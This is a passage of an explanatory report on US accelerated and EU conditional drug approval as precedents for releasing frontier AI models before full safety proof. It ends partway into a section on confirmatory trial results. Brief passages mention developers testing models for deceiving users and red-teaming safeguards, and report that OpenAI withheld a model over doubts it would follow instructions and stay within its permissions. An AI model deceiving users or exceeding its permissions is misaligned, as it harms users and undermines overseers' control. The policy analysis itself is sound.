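# Accelerated and conditional drug approval as a precedent for releasing AI models before full proof of safety

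## How drugs are sold before full proof, and how AI models are released

Accelerated approval in the United States and conditional marketing authorisation in the European Union let a company sell a medicine before it has finished proving that the medicine works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants accelerated approval, and the European Commission grants conditional marketing authorisation on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Both are for people with serious diseases and poor alternatives, and both require the company to complete the missing studies while patients are already taking the drug.

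AI developers face a similar choice about timing. They can test a new model at length before anyone outside the company uses it, or release it sooner and learn about its dangers from its use. Drug regulators have made roughly this kind of trade-off since 1992, so theirs is one of the few long records relevant to AI release. Interpreting that record requires knowing what regulators let a company postpone and what they require from the start.

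### Ordinary approval

A company normally tests a new compound in the laboratory and in animals, then in small groups of people to find a tolerable dose, and then in larger trials that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator reviews the results before the drug goes on sale. US law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled trials, and enough information to judge the drug safe for its labelled use. For decades the FDA usually interpreted "substantial evidence" as two convincing trials, but it has been relaxing that standard. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026), the agency's latest draft widens the circumstances in which one main trial is enough, provided the company adds supporting evidence such as results from other drugs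 of the same class. The European Commission (2006) described the European norm similarly, as extensive studies to ensure that a medicine is safe, of high quality and effective in the patients who will take it.

### Accelerated approval, step by step

This order of events is slow because a trial that counts deaths has to run until enough patients have died. In the HIV/AIDS crisis, patients who were likely to die within a few years could not wait that long. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) trace the accelerated approval pathway to that crisis and to the strict trial standards of the 1962 Kefauver Act, which first required US companies to prove effectiveness. The FDA issued its accelerated approval rules in December 1992, and Congress wrote the pathway into statute five years later.

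The agency describes the current steps in a draft guidance, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024). Clinical Leader (2026) reported in May that the agency had still not finalized it. The guidance is not binding, but most of what it describes comes from binding statutes and regulations.

To qualify for accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. FDA also considers how severe and how rare the condition is. A drug that works about as well as existing treatments can still qualify if it works by a different mechanism and many patients would respond to it differently.

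A drug trial can measure a clinical endpoint or a surrogate endpoint. A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives, such as symptom relief, mobility or length of life. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measure, usually a laboratory value, a scan or a physical sign, that researchers use to predict a clinical endpoint. Tumour shrinkage is a familiar example. Doctors can see it on a scan fairly quickly, whereas showing longer survival in the same cancer may take years and many more patients.

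Some surrogates predict benefit much better than others, and FDA treats them accordingly. Trials of many different drugs have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so the agency accepts blood pressure as a basis for ordinary approval. Body temperature during an infection is useless as a surrogate, since a drug can lower the fever without affecting the infection. Accelerated approval is for surrogates between these extremes, where an effect on the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit but nobody has yet shown that it does. Surrogates that FDA has placed in this category include the disappearance of tuberculosis bacteria from a patient's sputum and a rise in haemoglobin of more than one gram per decilitre after 24 weeks of treatment for sickle cell disease.

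FDA sets no numerical threshold for "reasonably likely" and calls the decision a matter of judgement. Evidence that a drug has a biological effect is not enough on its own. Reviewers look at how well scientists understand the biology of the disease, whether population studies link the surrogate to the outcome, and whether earlier drugs that improved the surrogate also helped patients. They may expect a larger effect on the surrogate from a drug with serious risks.

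A company can also seek accelerated approval based on an early clinical result, which FDA calls an intermediate clinical endpoint. The agency approved a treatment for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, a disease that destroys the brain's white matter in boys, because patients were alive and free of major disability at 24 months. This result measured the patients' health directly, not through a laboratory marker, but families still needed to know whether the effect would last. The approval was therefore provisional, and FDA required the company to keep following the boys.

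Accelerated approval formally keeps the same statutory standards for safety and effectiveness. The company must still provide substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that its drug affects the surrogate, but it may postpone proving that this effect benefits patients. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe the pathway as having a lower threshold for evidence, which seems the fairer description for a patient who wants to live longer. FDA also acknowledges that, because the trials are often smaller or shorter, it may know less at approval about side effects that are rare or slow to appear.

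By the date of approval, FDA must set the terms of the confirmatory trial, the study the company must run to verify the predicted benefit. These terms may include the protocol, enrolment targets and a completion date. Since a reform Congress passed in late 2022, FDA may also require the trial to be underway before approval, which generally means, among other things, that enrolment has begun (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Accelerated approval*). The drug's label must state the remaining uncertainty. The company must report on the trial about every 180 days, and FDA must publish what the company reports.

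The confirmatory trial normally measures a clinical endpoint in patients with the same disease. Early sale makes these patients harder to recruit, because people who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive something else. FDA therefore sometimes accepts a trial in a different but related group, such as patients at another stage of the disease. Its position is that a drug should not get accelerated approval if a proper confirmatory trial would be infeasible.

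If the trial verifies the benefit, FDA releases the company from the requirement, which the agency informally calls conversion. FDA may withdraw the approval if the trial fails, if the company does not pursue the trial with due diligence, if other evidence undermines the case that the drug is safe or effective, or if the company promotes the drug with false or misleading material. It can withdraw approval for the drug entirely or for only one of its uses.

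FDA granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Half of those approvals converted to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years. Use of the pathway has grown quickly since the late 2010s, and in April 2026 Kaltenboeck and colleagues put the number of drugs on the US market under accelerated approval at about 200. The two totals are not directly comparable because one drug can have several accelerated approvals for different uses.

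The pathway's purpose has shifted. Cancer drugs became a large part of the total, and companies now commonly use the pathway for rare diseases as well. Small biotechnology firms with little money can start earning from a drug years before they could otherwise afford to finish testing it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues regard this as using the pathway for an economic purpose, when FDA built it to solve a problem of timing.

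### One drug through the steps

Pembrolizumab, which Merck sells as Keytruda, shows the pathway at its best. The drug blocks PD-1, a protein on immune cells that tumours use to avoid attack. By 2014 Merck had tested it in people with advanced melanoma whose disease had progressed despite ipilimumab, an earlier immune therapy. Tumours shrank substantially in 24 per cent of the 89 patients who received the dose FDA later approved. It was not yet known whether patients would live longer, and the label included this caveat. FDA granted accelerated approval on 4 September 2014, based on the response rate and how long the responses lasted.

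Merck was already well into a larger trial, which had begun enrolling in 2013. It randomly assigned 834 patients who had never taken ipilimumab to receive either that drug or pembrolizumab. These patients were a different but related population, which FDA allows. After a year, about 74 and 68 per cent of patients in the two pembrolizumab groups were alive, compared with 58 per cent of those on ipilimumab. FDA converted the approval on 18 December 2015, a little over fifteen months after first granting it.

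Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that Merck credits the pathway with bringing Keytruda to patients about three years sooner than ordinary approval would have. That is twice the interval between the two FDA decisions, so the company must be counting more than the wait for this one trial. For cancer drugs in general, Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate of 263,000 life-years gained across 911,000 patients by 2022. That averages about three and a half months each, though some patients will have gained years and others nothing.

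The case was also easy to settle because the confirmatory trial had started before approval and had a good comparator, which the drug clearly outperformed.

### Conditional marketing authorisation

The European pathway is younger. Its legal provision came into force in November 2005, and the detailed rules followed in April 2006. The European Commission granted the first authorisation, for the cancer drug Sutent, on 19 July 2006, according to EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, its report on the pathway's first ten years.

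A medicine comes within its scope if it is for a seriously debilitating or life-threatening disease, for a recognised public health emergency, or for a rare disease under the EU's "orphan" scheme. It must then meet all four of these criteria:

1. Its benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far.
2. The company is likely to be able to supply comprehensive clinical data later.
3. It will fulfil an unmet medical need.
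4. The benefit to public health of having it immediately outweighs the risk that comes from the missing data.

The first and last of these criteria are similar but distinct. A regulator could decide that a drug does more good than harm, on the available evidence, and still think it wiser to wait for the next trial. In practice the first criterion has mattered most. EMA's scientific committee considered and turned down a conditional authorisation 22 times in the first ten years, and each time its reasons included a negative balance of benefit and risk. It concluded only once that the company was unlikely to deliver the remaining data.

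In *Guideline on the scientific application and the practical arrangements necessary to implement* (2016), a guide to the Commission's rules, the agency explains how it interprets the criteria. A company may rely on an intermediate endpoint that is reasonably likely to translate into clinical benefit, much as in the United States. But the European route also covers drugs whose trials measured the right thing in too few people or for too short a time. Although the clinical data may be incomplete, laboratory and manufacturing data must be comprehensive from the start, except in emergencies. EMA also gives a reason for caution that applies to any early release, which is that the benefits observed so far have to look compelling because nobody can estimate precisely the risks from missing data.

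The authorisation comes with specific obligations, which are studies or data that the company must submit afterwards. In the first ten years, EMA imposed an average of about two studies per medicine, and most were already running at the time. Most of the studies measured a different main endpoint from the one that supported the original authorisation. *Conditional Marketing Authorisation* (Marcal, 2023), a presentation by EMA's liaison official to FDA, describes a company that had a single trial with no comparison group. EMA asked it to follow those patients for longer and to submit a randomised trial against standard treatment.

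The authorisation is valid for one year. To keep it, the company applies for renewal and reports on its obligations, and EMA reviews whether the benefits still outweigh the risks given the new data. Once the company has met its obligations, the Commission can convert the authorisation into a standard one. If the company breaches them, the Commission can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and can also fine the company.

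EMA reports that the European Commission had granted 30 conditional authorisations by the end of June 2016. Eleven had become standard authorisations and 17 were still conditional. The companies had withdrawn the other two, both pandemic influenza vaccines, for commercial reasons. Companies took about four years on average to provide comprehensive data. By 2022 the total had passed 70, excluding vaccines, so the European pathway remains much smaller than accelerated approval in the US.

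Applicants asked for a conditional authorisation at the outset in only 14 of those first 30 cases. In the rest, the idea came up during the assessment or on re-examination, which EMA took as a sign that companies were reluctant to use it.

These rules will change. EMA (2026) welcomed the publication of a new EU medicines law on 3 December 2026, and the law enters into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Under the final compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026), renewal remains annual for the first three years and then happens every two years. Companies will also be able to get conditional permission for a new use of a medicine already on sale, which the present rules do not allow. The Commission's health department, in *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), gives late 2028 as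 the date from which the law will generally apply, and the Commission has yet to adopt the detailed act on conditional authorisation.

### What happens if nobody acts

The US accelerated and EU conditional pathways share most of their logic but differ in what happens when a year passes without a decision. A conditional EU authorisation must be renewed every year, whereas a US accelerated approval continues unless the company asks FDA to withdraw it or the agency starts proceedings itself, as the consultancy PROMETRIKA notes in its *Regulatory Corner*. Even a standard EU authorisation needs one renewal, after five years, according to *Fast to market vs robustness of data* (Skovlund, 2024).

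| | Accelerated approval (US) | Conditional marketing authorisation (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| In use since | 1992 | 2006 |
| Basis for early sale | Effect on a surrogate or early clinical endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict benefit | Benefits outweigh risks on clinical data that are not yet comprehensive |
| Proof still owed | Confirmatory trial | Specific obligations, mostly clinical studies |
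| Progress reports | About every 180 days | Every year |
| Duration | No expiry date; lasts until the company or FDA ends it | One year; lapses unless renewed |
| New use of a drug already on sale | Possible | Not possible until the new law applies |

Suppose a company's follow-up study is two years late. In the EU, the company has had to argue twice in that time for keeping its drug on the market. In the United States, it has had to file reports, but the drug stays on sale unless FDA decides to open a case against it, which takes staff, time and some willingness to be unpopular. On paper, the EU rules put more pressure on the company, but the rules alone don't show whether regulators have actually let an authorisation lapse over a late study.

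### How a frontier AI model reaches the public

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available. Only a few companies can build such models, and in 2026 they follow a fairly settled sequence of steps when releasing them, though the details differ by company.

The release process for an AI model begins with internal tests, some of them during training. Staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how well it carries out long tasks without supervision. They attack its safeguards to see what it takes to get round them. They also look for bad conduct by the model itself, such as deceiving its users. Outside specialists, including government institutes, often get access before release, usually for a short period.

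The company then compares the results with its safety framework, a document in which it has already set out which capabilities it would regard as dangerous and what protections it would want in place before releasing a model that had them. The company writes the framework, interprets it and can revise it. If its managers are satisfied, the company releases the model and publishes a report, often called a "system card", describing the tests and their results.

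Developers may open a model to everyone on the first day, through an app and an interface for other companies' software, or they may start with selected customers. Some publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download and run the model. They cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

The last step is monitoring. Automated filters flag suspicious requests, staff close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and users and researchers report failures that the tests missed. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can tighten its safeguards or take it offline. Developers often replace a model with a newer one within months, which is less time than it takes to enrol patients in most confirmatory trials.

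Pre-release assurance consists of the tests, reviews and arguments, produced before anyone gets access, that are meant to show the model is acceptably safe. Deployment evidence is what the developer and others learn from real use. The rules described above cover only medicines, so applying them to AI does not carry the authority of FDA or EMA. Compared with drug approval, AI release has two gaps. First, no agency in the United States or the EU has to approve a frontier model before the public can use it, although laws in California and the EU now require some of the documentation. Second, the developer usually has no equivalent of a confirmatory trial to complete. It monitors the model after release, but without a list of unanswered safety questions, a deadline for answering each one, and a permission that depends on the answers.

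Accelerated approval mainly lets a company postpone proof that its drug helps, whereas an AI developer that released a model early would postpone proof that the model does not do serious harm. That harm could affect people who never chose to use the model.

Developers have to rely partly on evidence from deployment, because no laboratory can reproduce what millions of users will try. People disagree about how much a developer may leave unproven at release, expecting to learn it from use, and what the developer should owe the public in exchange.

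## Three views on releasing AI models before full proof

Most views on releasing AI models before full proof of safety fall into three groups. Some people want developers to release models early and learn from their use. Others want a developer to show that a model is safe before anyone outside the company gets it. People in the middle would allow early release if the developer accepts obligations that others can enforce. People who write about drug policy have had a similar argument for about thirty years, mostly about HIV and cancer. What they wrote about drugs does not commit them to any position on AI.

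### Release early and learn from use

A regulator that approves a harmful drug usually finds out, because doctors can identify at least some of the victims. Holding back a good drug also leads to deaths, but nobody can say which patients would have survived. Supporters of accelerated approval have therefore tried to estimate the total benefit. Their best-known figure is 263,000 life-years gained by cancer patients, where a life-year is one extra year lived by one person.

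According to *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, Johnson & Johnson's medicines division funded the research behind this estimate and carried it out with a team led by Ágnes Benedict at Evidera, a research consultancy. Johnson & Johnson sells cancer drugs that received accelerated approval, so it has an interest in the result.

The researchers took 69 cancer treatments that received accelerated approval between 2006 and 2022 and had survival data. For each one they estimated from trial results how much longer patients lived because of the treatment, and from sales and usage data how many Americans took it. They counted the benefit from the date of accelerated approval to the date of full approval, and they included drugs that companies later withdrew, according to Johnson & Johnson's *Cancer patients need more time*. In simplified form, the calculation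 is:

life-years gained = sum over all treatments of (patients treated early × average extra years of survival)

If 10,000 people took a drug before its full approval and lived six months longer on average, the drug would add 5,000 life-years to the total. A drug that shortened lives would subtract from it.

The result depends heavily on assumptions about survival. In *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2024), Patterson and colleagues report totals from 148,000 to 368,000 life-years in different scenarios, or about two to five months per patient. BioCentury's *Quantifying impact of accelerated approval on life extension* (2024) called the headline number far from firm and almost certainly too low. The model leaves out treatments without survival data and does not count symptom relief.

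It also needs an assumption about how long patients would otherwise have waited. Patterson and colleagues quote FDA's own figure for cancer drugs, a median of 3.1 years, which is close to the three years Merck claims for Keytruda. These figures may somewhat overstate the time the pathway saves. A company that could not sell its drug until the final trial was over would have had a strong reason to finish that trial sooner, and would have found it easier to recruit patients.

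In a separate estimate, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* puts the gain for people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for those over 65, at about 76,000 life-years between 2012 and 2022. More than two-thirds of this came from three uses of immune therapies, one in melanoma and two in lung cancer. Patients gained no life-years from 41 of the approved uses (45.6 per cent), and lymphoma patients lost some.

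An opponent of early approval would point to those 41 uses. A supporter would answer that nobody knew in advance which few drugs would account for most of the benefit, and that a regulator who waited to find out would have delayed those drugs too. Patterson and colleagues, who work at the National Pharmaceutical Council, a policy group funded by drug companies, make a similar argument. They object to research that counts drugs rather than patients, since some drugs reach far more people than others. They add that confirmatory trials often enrol people at an earlier stage of disease, when a gain in survival is harder to show. A drug that fails to beat the existing treatment in such a trial may still work about as well.

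OpenAI makes the most developed argument for releasing AI models early, a policy it calls "iterative deployment". The company releases a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. It argues partly that people benefit from having the technology sooner, but it gives at least as much weight to the information it gains from each release.

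Before OpenAI opened GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to outside developers, its staff worried a good deal about political disinformation. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reported that actual misuse was much more varied, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. Its staff had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) concluded more generally that there is a limit to what laboratory testing can reveal.

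OpenAI gave a more theoretical defence in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company had once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, to arrive in a single jump. Developers would then have no comparable systems to practise on, so they would be wise to treat even weak models with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees progress as continuous. On this view, today's model is the best available guide to later ones, and a company that does not release its models misses lessons it will need. Release also gives society time to adapt to each model before the next one arrives.

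Under accelerated approval, FDA gets its missing evidence from the confirmatory trial and learns relatively little from ordinary sales about whether a drug works. OpenAI, by contrast, treats the release itself as a large part of the investigation.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. He wrote that this could happen at some point, for example if releases gave too much help to malicious people or sped up an unsafe race.

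Supporters of early release also worry that an approval system would reduce competition. Preparing an application costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and the large one can afford it more easily. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by an American research group that is generally critical of the big technology companies, takes this worry seriously. It notes that Microsoft lobbied for a licensing scheme, asks whether such a scheme would favour incumbents, and accepts that the FDA's hurdles have hindered competition among drug companies. In 2023, Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models and test them before release. His company was already well ahead of most of its rivals, and licensing might have helped it stay there.

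Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whose essay the institute quotes, object more broadly that licensing is a recipe for technological stagnation and would endanger American leadership in computing. Accelerated approval gives their argument some indirect support, because small biotechnology firms rely on it for early revenue. Small AI developers might benefit from early release in the same way, although very few can afford to train a frontier model.

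### Prove safety before release

In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the drug, but more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) opens with this story and suggests that AI may now be at a similar moment, with companies deciding for themselves which tests to run.

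Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared AI with drugs on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* in October 2026. He observed that nobody can invent a drug and simply start selling it. The company first has to convince the FDA, which takes a great deal of work and costs something like a billion dollars. He thinks AI companies should have to do at least as much. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reported the proposal in English, and the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 gave a fuller account in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

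Hinton wants to put the burden of proof on AI companies, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. They would have to assemble evidence that a model is safe and submit it to independent assessment before release. At present, a company releases a model, the public discovers what is wrong with it, and the company tries to repair the damage. Hinton does not want to halt AI, because he thinks that nobody can really stop it and that its value in science, medicine and education is too great to refuse. He had recently attended a private briefing for US senators where the idea of requiring evidence first came up, and left slightly more hopeful, though he recognised that the senators who came were those already worried about AI.

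Hinton's urgency comes from the use of AI to improve AI, which he thinks is already under way. He guesses that only a year or two remains before the situation becomes much worse, though he described this estimate as speculation. If he is even roughly right, there are fewer releases left to learn from than OpenAI's argument for learning from each release seems to require.

OpenAI had also just held back its newest model. 凤凰网 reports that tests had raised doubts about whether the model would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. This could be evidence that a company can restrain itself without a regulator. Hinton's supporters would say that the public should not have to depend on a company doing so every time, especially when competitors are close behind.

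The AI Now Institute also argues that a regulator has more leverage before a product goes on sale than after. Before the sale, the company wants the regulator's approval, so it has a strong reason to produce good evidence. Afterward, the regulator has to take that approval away from a company that is already earning money from the product. The institute finds that FDA's power drops considerably at this point, and that FDA also has a worse record of using it. Fines are a weak substitute in AI, because the largest companies can budget for them as an ordinary business expense.

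Requiring approval before release also produces knowledge. Citing the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, the institute says that people understood little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI models are similarly opaque, and their developers have commercial reasons to keep them so. FDA also assesses whether a drug works, whereas AI policy has mostly concentrated on harms. Unless someone measures a model's benefits, nobody can tell whether they outweigh its dangers.

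Even so, the institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency for AI, and it calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thinks FDA's methods suit specific applications best, such as a system that screens job applicants, because a regulator can check how well they perform a defined task. It is much more doubtful about base models, the general-purpose systems that other companies build on, because no one can list all their possible harms in advance.

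The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is more willing to start with the general-purpose model. In *Safe Before Sale* (2023), written for the institute, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop argue that a defect in such a model can pass into every product built on it, so a regulator that looks only at the products intervenes late. They propose scrutiny throughout a model's life, drawing on the FDA's oversight of high-risk products. The developer would have to demonstrate safety at several points, and the regulator would have extensive access to the model and the records behind it. Despite the report's title, much of this scrutiny would take place after the model goes on sale.

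Salvador sets out the most detailed procedure. It applies to any model whose training would use more than a set amount of computation, and the first approval comes before training begins. The developer describes the planned model, its timetable and how it expects the model's abilities to grow. The regulator verifies that agreed safety and security measures are in place, then grants a training authorisation.

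While the developer trains the model under the regulator's monitoring, the two draw up a "certification basis", which lists the specific requirements the model must meet before the developer can legally deploy it, with an experiment for each. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card stating where and how the developer may use it and which safety measures must continue.

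Salvador's main precedent is aircraft certification, with the FDA as a secondary one. He notes that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the time of his writing, with more than ten million flights a year. He also admits that his plan has weaknesses. Experts would need to agree on a complete list of requirements and invent experiments that reliably test them, and the amount of computation may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. A developer could also evade the system by using an unapproved model internally. This is partly why he wants to require approval before training, since a model can do harm or be stolen before its public release.

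On competition, Salvador answers that few firms can train frontier models, so a regulator would have few cases. This makes the scheme easier to run but doesn't address the concerns of firms that hope to start training such models.

Critics of accelerated approval seldom go as far as Hinton does on AI. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of FDA, argued in the 2014 commentary *Can Expedited Drug Approval Without Expedited Follow-up Be Trusted?* that a regulator that speeds up approval must also speed up the later studies. Approval matters because doctors and patients rely on it without examining the trials. If FDA allows a drug to be sold before part of the proof is in, they are relying partly on a promise of later studies, and slow follow-up leaves them doing so for years.

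This is an objection to slow follow-up. It supports requiring full proof first only if one also believes that companies and regulators will keep letting the follow-up run late. Carpenter and Carson Ezell have since analyzed approval of AI models.

### Release early, on conditions that someone can enforce

Kaltenboeck and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices. They interviewed 15 people, including company staff, insurers, patients' representatives and regulatory experts, and then discussed the findings with industry leaders and others at a two-day meeting. They conclude that, subject to many conditions, the pathway's premise "remains sound" for serious illnesses with few good treatments.

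Some drugs approved before full proof will fail. A regulator that never approved such a drug would be waiting too long, so a failure does not by itself show that the system has broken down. The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed regarded the pathway as successful if a drug that failed its trial left the market promptly and by the proper procedure. A patient representative said that patients do not expect perfection, but that a delayed confirmatory trial can feel "like a broken promise".

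The paper's proposals are meant to make the promise harder to break. Before the confirmatory trial, FDA would state publicly how much clinical benefit it expected from a given change in the surrogate and how long that benefit should take to appear. This would make it harder for a company to redefine success after a disappointing result. If the company missed its deadline and FDA did not accept the explanation, the agency might have to begin withdrawal. When a surrogate failed to predict benefit, FDA would publish an account of what went wrong so that the next company could learn from it.

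Patients in a confirmatory trial must give informed consent, but patients who get the same drug from their own doctor often do not know that its benefit is still unproven. ICER's paper suggests asking for their consent too. Under another proposal, insurers would pay no more than the expected value of the drug's effects and could revise the price as evidence arrived. FDA might also reserve the pathway for diseases that shorten life or cause disability beyond a fixed threshold.

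These conditions burden small companies most. Stealth BioTherapeutics developed a drug for Barth syndrome, a rare genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The company had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, which conflicted with FDA's newer requirement that the trial be under way by then. Some of the people ICER consulted also opposed automatic expiry dates for drugs with overdue trials, because FDA could no longer treat a difficult case differently from a negligent one.

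Nobody ICER interviewed wanted drugs to be approved on safety alone. The interviewees thought that insurers might refuse to pay for such drugs, so only wealthy patients would get them, and that companies would have little reason to find out whether the drugs worked.

In AI, the nearest equivalent is staged release, in which a developer gives access to a small group first and widens it as evidence comes in. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2, which could write fairly convincing paragraphs and so raised fears of automated propaganda. The company published the smallest version in February 2019, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers on questions including whether readers found the model's text credible. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Irene Solaiman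 and colleagues reported no strong evidence of misuse by the time of the last release.

Solaiman later argued in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that the usual choice between "open" and "closed" is too crude. She described a range of options, from a model that nobody outside the company can use, through gradual access and paid access over the internet, to one that anyone can download in full. Wider access lets more outsiders find faults but gives the developer less control over how people use the model.

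This method is more like ordinary drug trials, which start with small groups and move to larger ones, than like accelerated approval. The FDA usually opens a drug to all eligible patients on the day it grants approval. A staged AI release can limit how many people are exposed until the developer knows more, which seems an advantage over the drug pathway.

However, staging provides only half of what ICER asks for. OpenAI chose the GPT-2 timetable, interpreted the evidence and decided when to proceed, and no outside body had the power to stop it. A release under enforceable conditions would need someone other than the developer to decide whether the evidence from one stage justified the next. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discusses a similar approach, with government licences for wide deployment and continued monitoring of the model's abilities and uses.

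People on both sides distrust the compromise. Those who agree with Hinton will suspect that the conditions will have little effect once millions of people depend on the model, while those who agree with Thierer and Chilson will expect more and more conditions until they amount to an approval system anyway.

### The questions on which they part

Much of this disagreement concerns matters of fact, and the drug record bears on several of them.

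1. Do early measures predict the outcomes that matter? This question is awkward for everyone. If a short test predicts real harm well, a long wait adds little. If it predicts badly, early release is riskier, but a developer will also struggle to prove safety by testing for longer in the laboratory.
2. Do companies complete the studies they postpone? ICER's position depends on this more than any other, and so does the force of Carpenter's criticism.
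3. Can a regulator or a company remove a product once people rely on it? Early release is much easier to defend if a mistake can be undone.
4. Does an AI model resemble a drug closely enough for any of this to carry over? A drug has a stated use, for example, whereas a frontier model has no single one.
5. Does harm show in time? OpenAI's argument requires mistakes to appear while they are still small enough to correct. A spam campaign may well do so. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon might give no earlier warning, and the developer would then learn the lesson too late to use it.

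## Do early measures predict the outcomes that matter?

Early measures range from very good predictors to useless ones, and a regulator often has to rely on one before anyone knows how well it predicts. The usual mistake is to assume that a drug that improves the measure will make patients live longer because patients who do well on the measure live longer.

### How a good sign can mislead

In a hypothetical trial, 100 cancer patients take an old drug and another 100 take a new one. In each group, half the patients have a slow-growing cancer and half have a fast-growing one. Neither drug affects survival. After two years, in both groups, 80 per cent of the patients with slow-growing cancers and 20 per cent of those with fast-growing ones are alive.

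Slow-growing tumours happen to shrink more easily. The old drug shrinks 20 slow tumours and 5 fast ones, while the new drug shrinks 40 slow ones and 10 fast ones.

| | Old drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose tumours shrank | 25 | 50 |
| Of these, alive after two years | 17 (68%) | 34 (68%) |
| Patients whose tumours did not shrink | 75 | 50 |
| Of these, alive after two years | 33 (44%) | 16 (32%) |
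| All patients alive after two years | 50 | 50 |

On both drugs, patients whose tumours shrank did much better than the rest. The new drug shrank tumours in twice as many patients, but 50 patients are alive, the same number as on the old drug. Someone who knew only the old drug's results might have predicted 56. Shrinkage was mostly a sign that the patient had a slow cancer, and causing it in more patients did not change the course of the disease. If the new drug also had a side effect that killed three people, fewer patients would be alive than on the old drug, even though twice as many had tumours that shrank.

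*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two questions about surrogates, the early measures used in place of a final outcome. The first is whether patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the final outcome, which researchers can check in any group of patients. The second is whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome. To answer that, researchers need several randomised trials that measured both effects. They can then calculate R², the share of the variation in one effect that the other accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1.

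An early measure can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting how much a drug will improve their outcomes. In 12 trials with nearly 12,000 women who took drugs for breast cancer before surgery, those whose tumour had disappeared by the time of surgery had less than half the risk of a relapse or similar setback at any given time, compared with those whose tumour remained. Yet across the trials, differences in how many tumours the drugs cleared explained only 3% of the variation in how well they prevented these setbacks (R² = 0.03). Critics of that analysis objected that there were only 12 trials and that the treatments differed a lot. Buyse and colleagues accept that it has limits, but reply that the link within patients cannot substitute for evidence of a link across trials. FDA accepts tumour disappearance as a surrogate for accelerated approval but still requires long-term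 results for full approval.

A different surrogate predicted survival well in the same disease. In eight trials of drugs for early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type driven by a growth protein, the effect on survival without relapse predicted the effect on overall survival with an R² of 0.85. It took about six years for a fifth of the patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so a good surrogate can save years.

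Doctors can also make a surrogate less predictive by acting on it. If a woman still has a tumour at surgery, her doctor may give her stronger treatment afterwards. If that works, she may live as long as a woman whose first drug cleared the tumour, and the better first drug then shows no advantage in survival. New treatments can also make a surrogate less predictive over time. One example is progression-free survival (how long patients live without their cancer getting worse) in advanced bowel cancer. Buyse and colleagues cite an R² of 0.98 from ten trials run when doctors had few drugs to use after the first one failed. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46.

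Sometimes a drug improves a surrogate measure but increases deaths. Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack can be a warning of sudden death, so doctors hoped to save lives by suppressing them. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a randomised trial began testing this approach in 1987. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but by 1989 more patients had died on two of them, flecainide and encainide, than on placebo. The FDA had approved flecainide in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder.

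### What the follow-up trials found

Cancer has the best record to check, because most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval since 1992 and full approval by August 2024. For 86 of these uses, the early evidence was mainly the proportion of patients whose tumours shrank.

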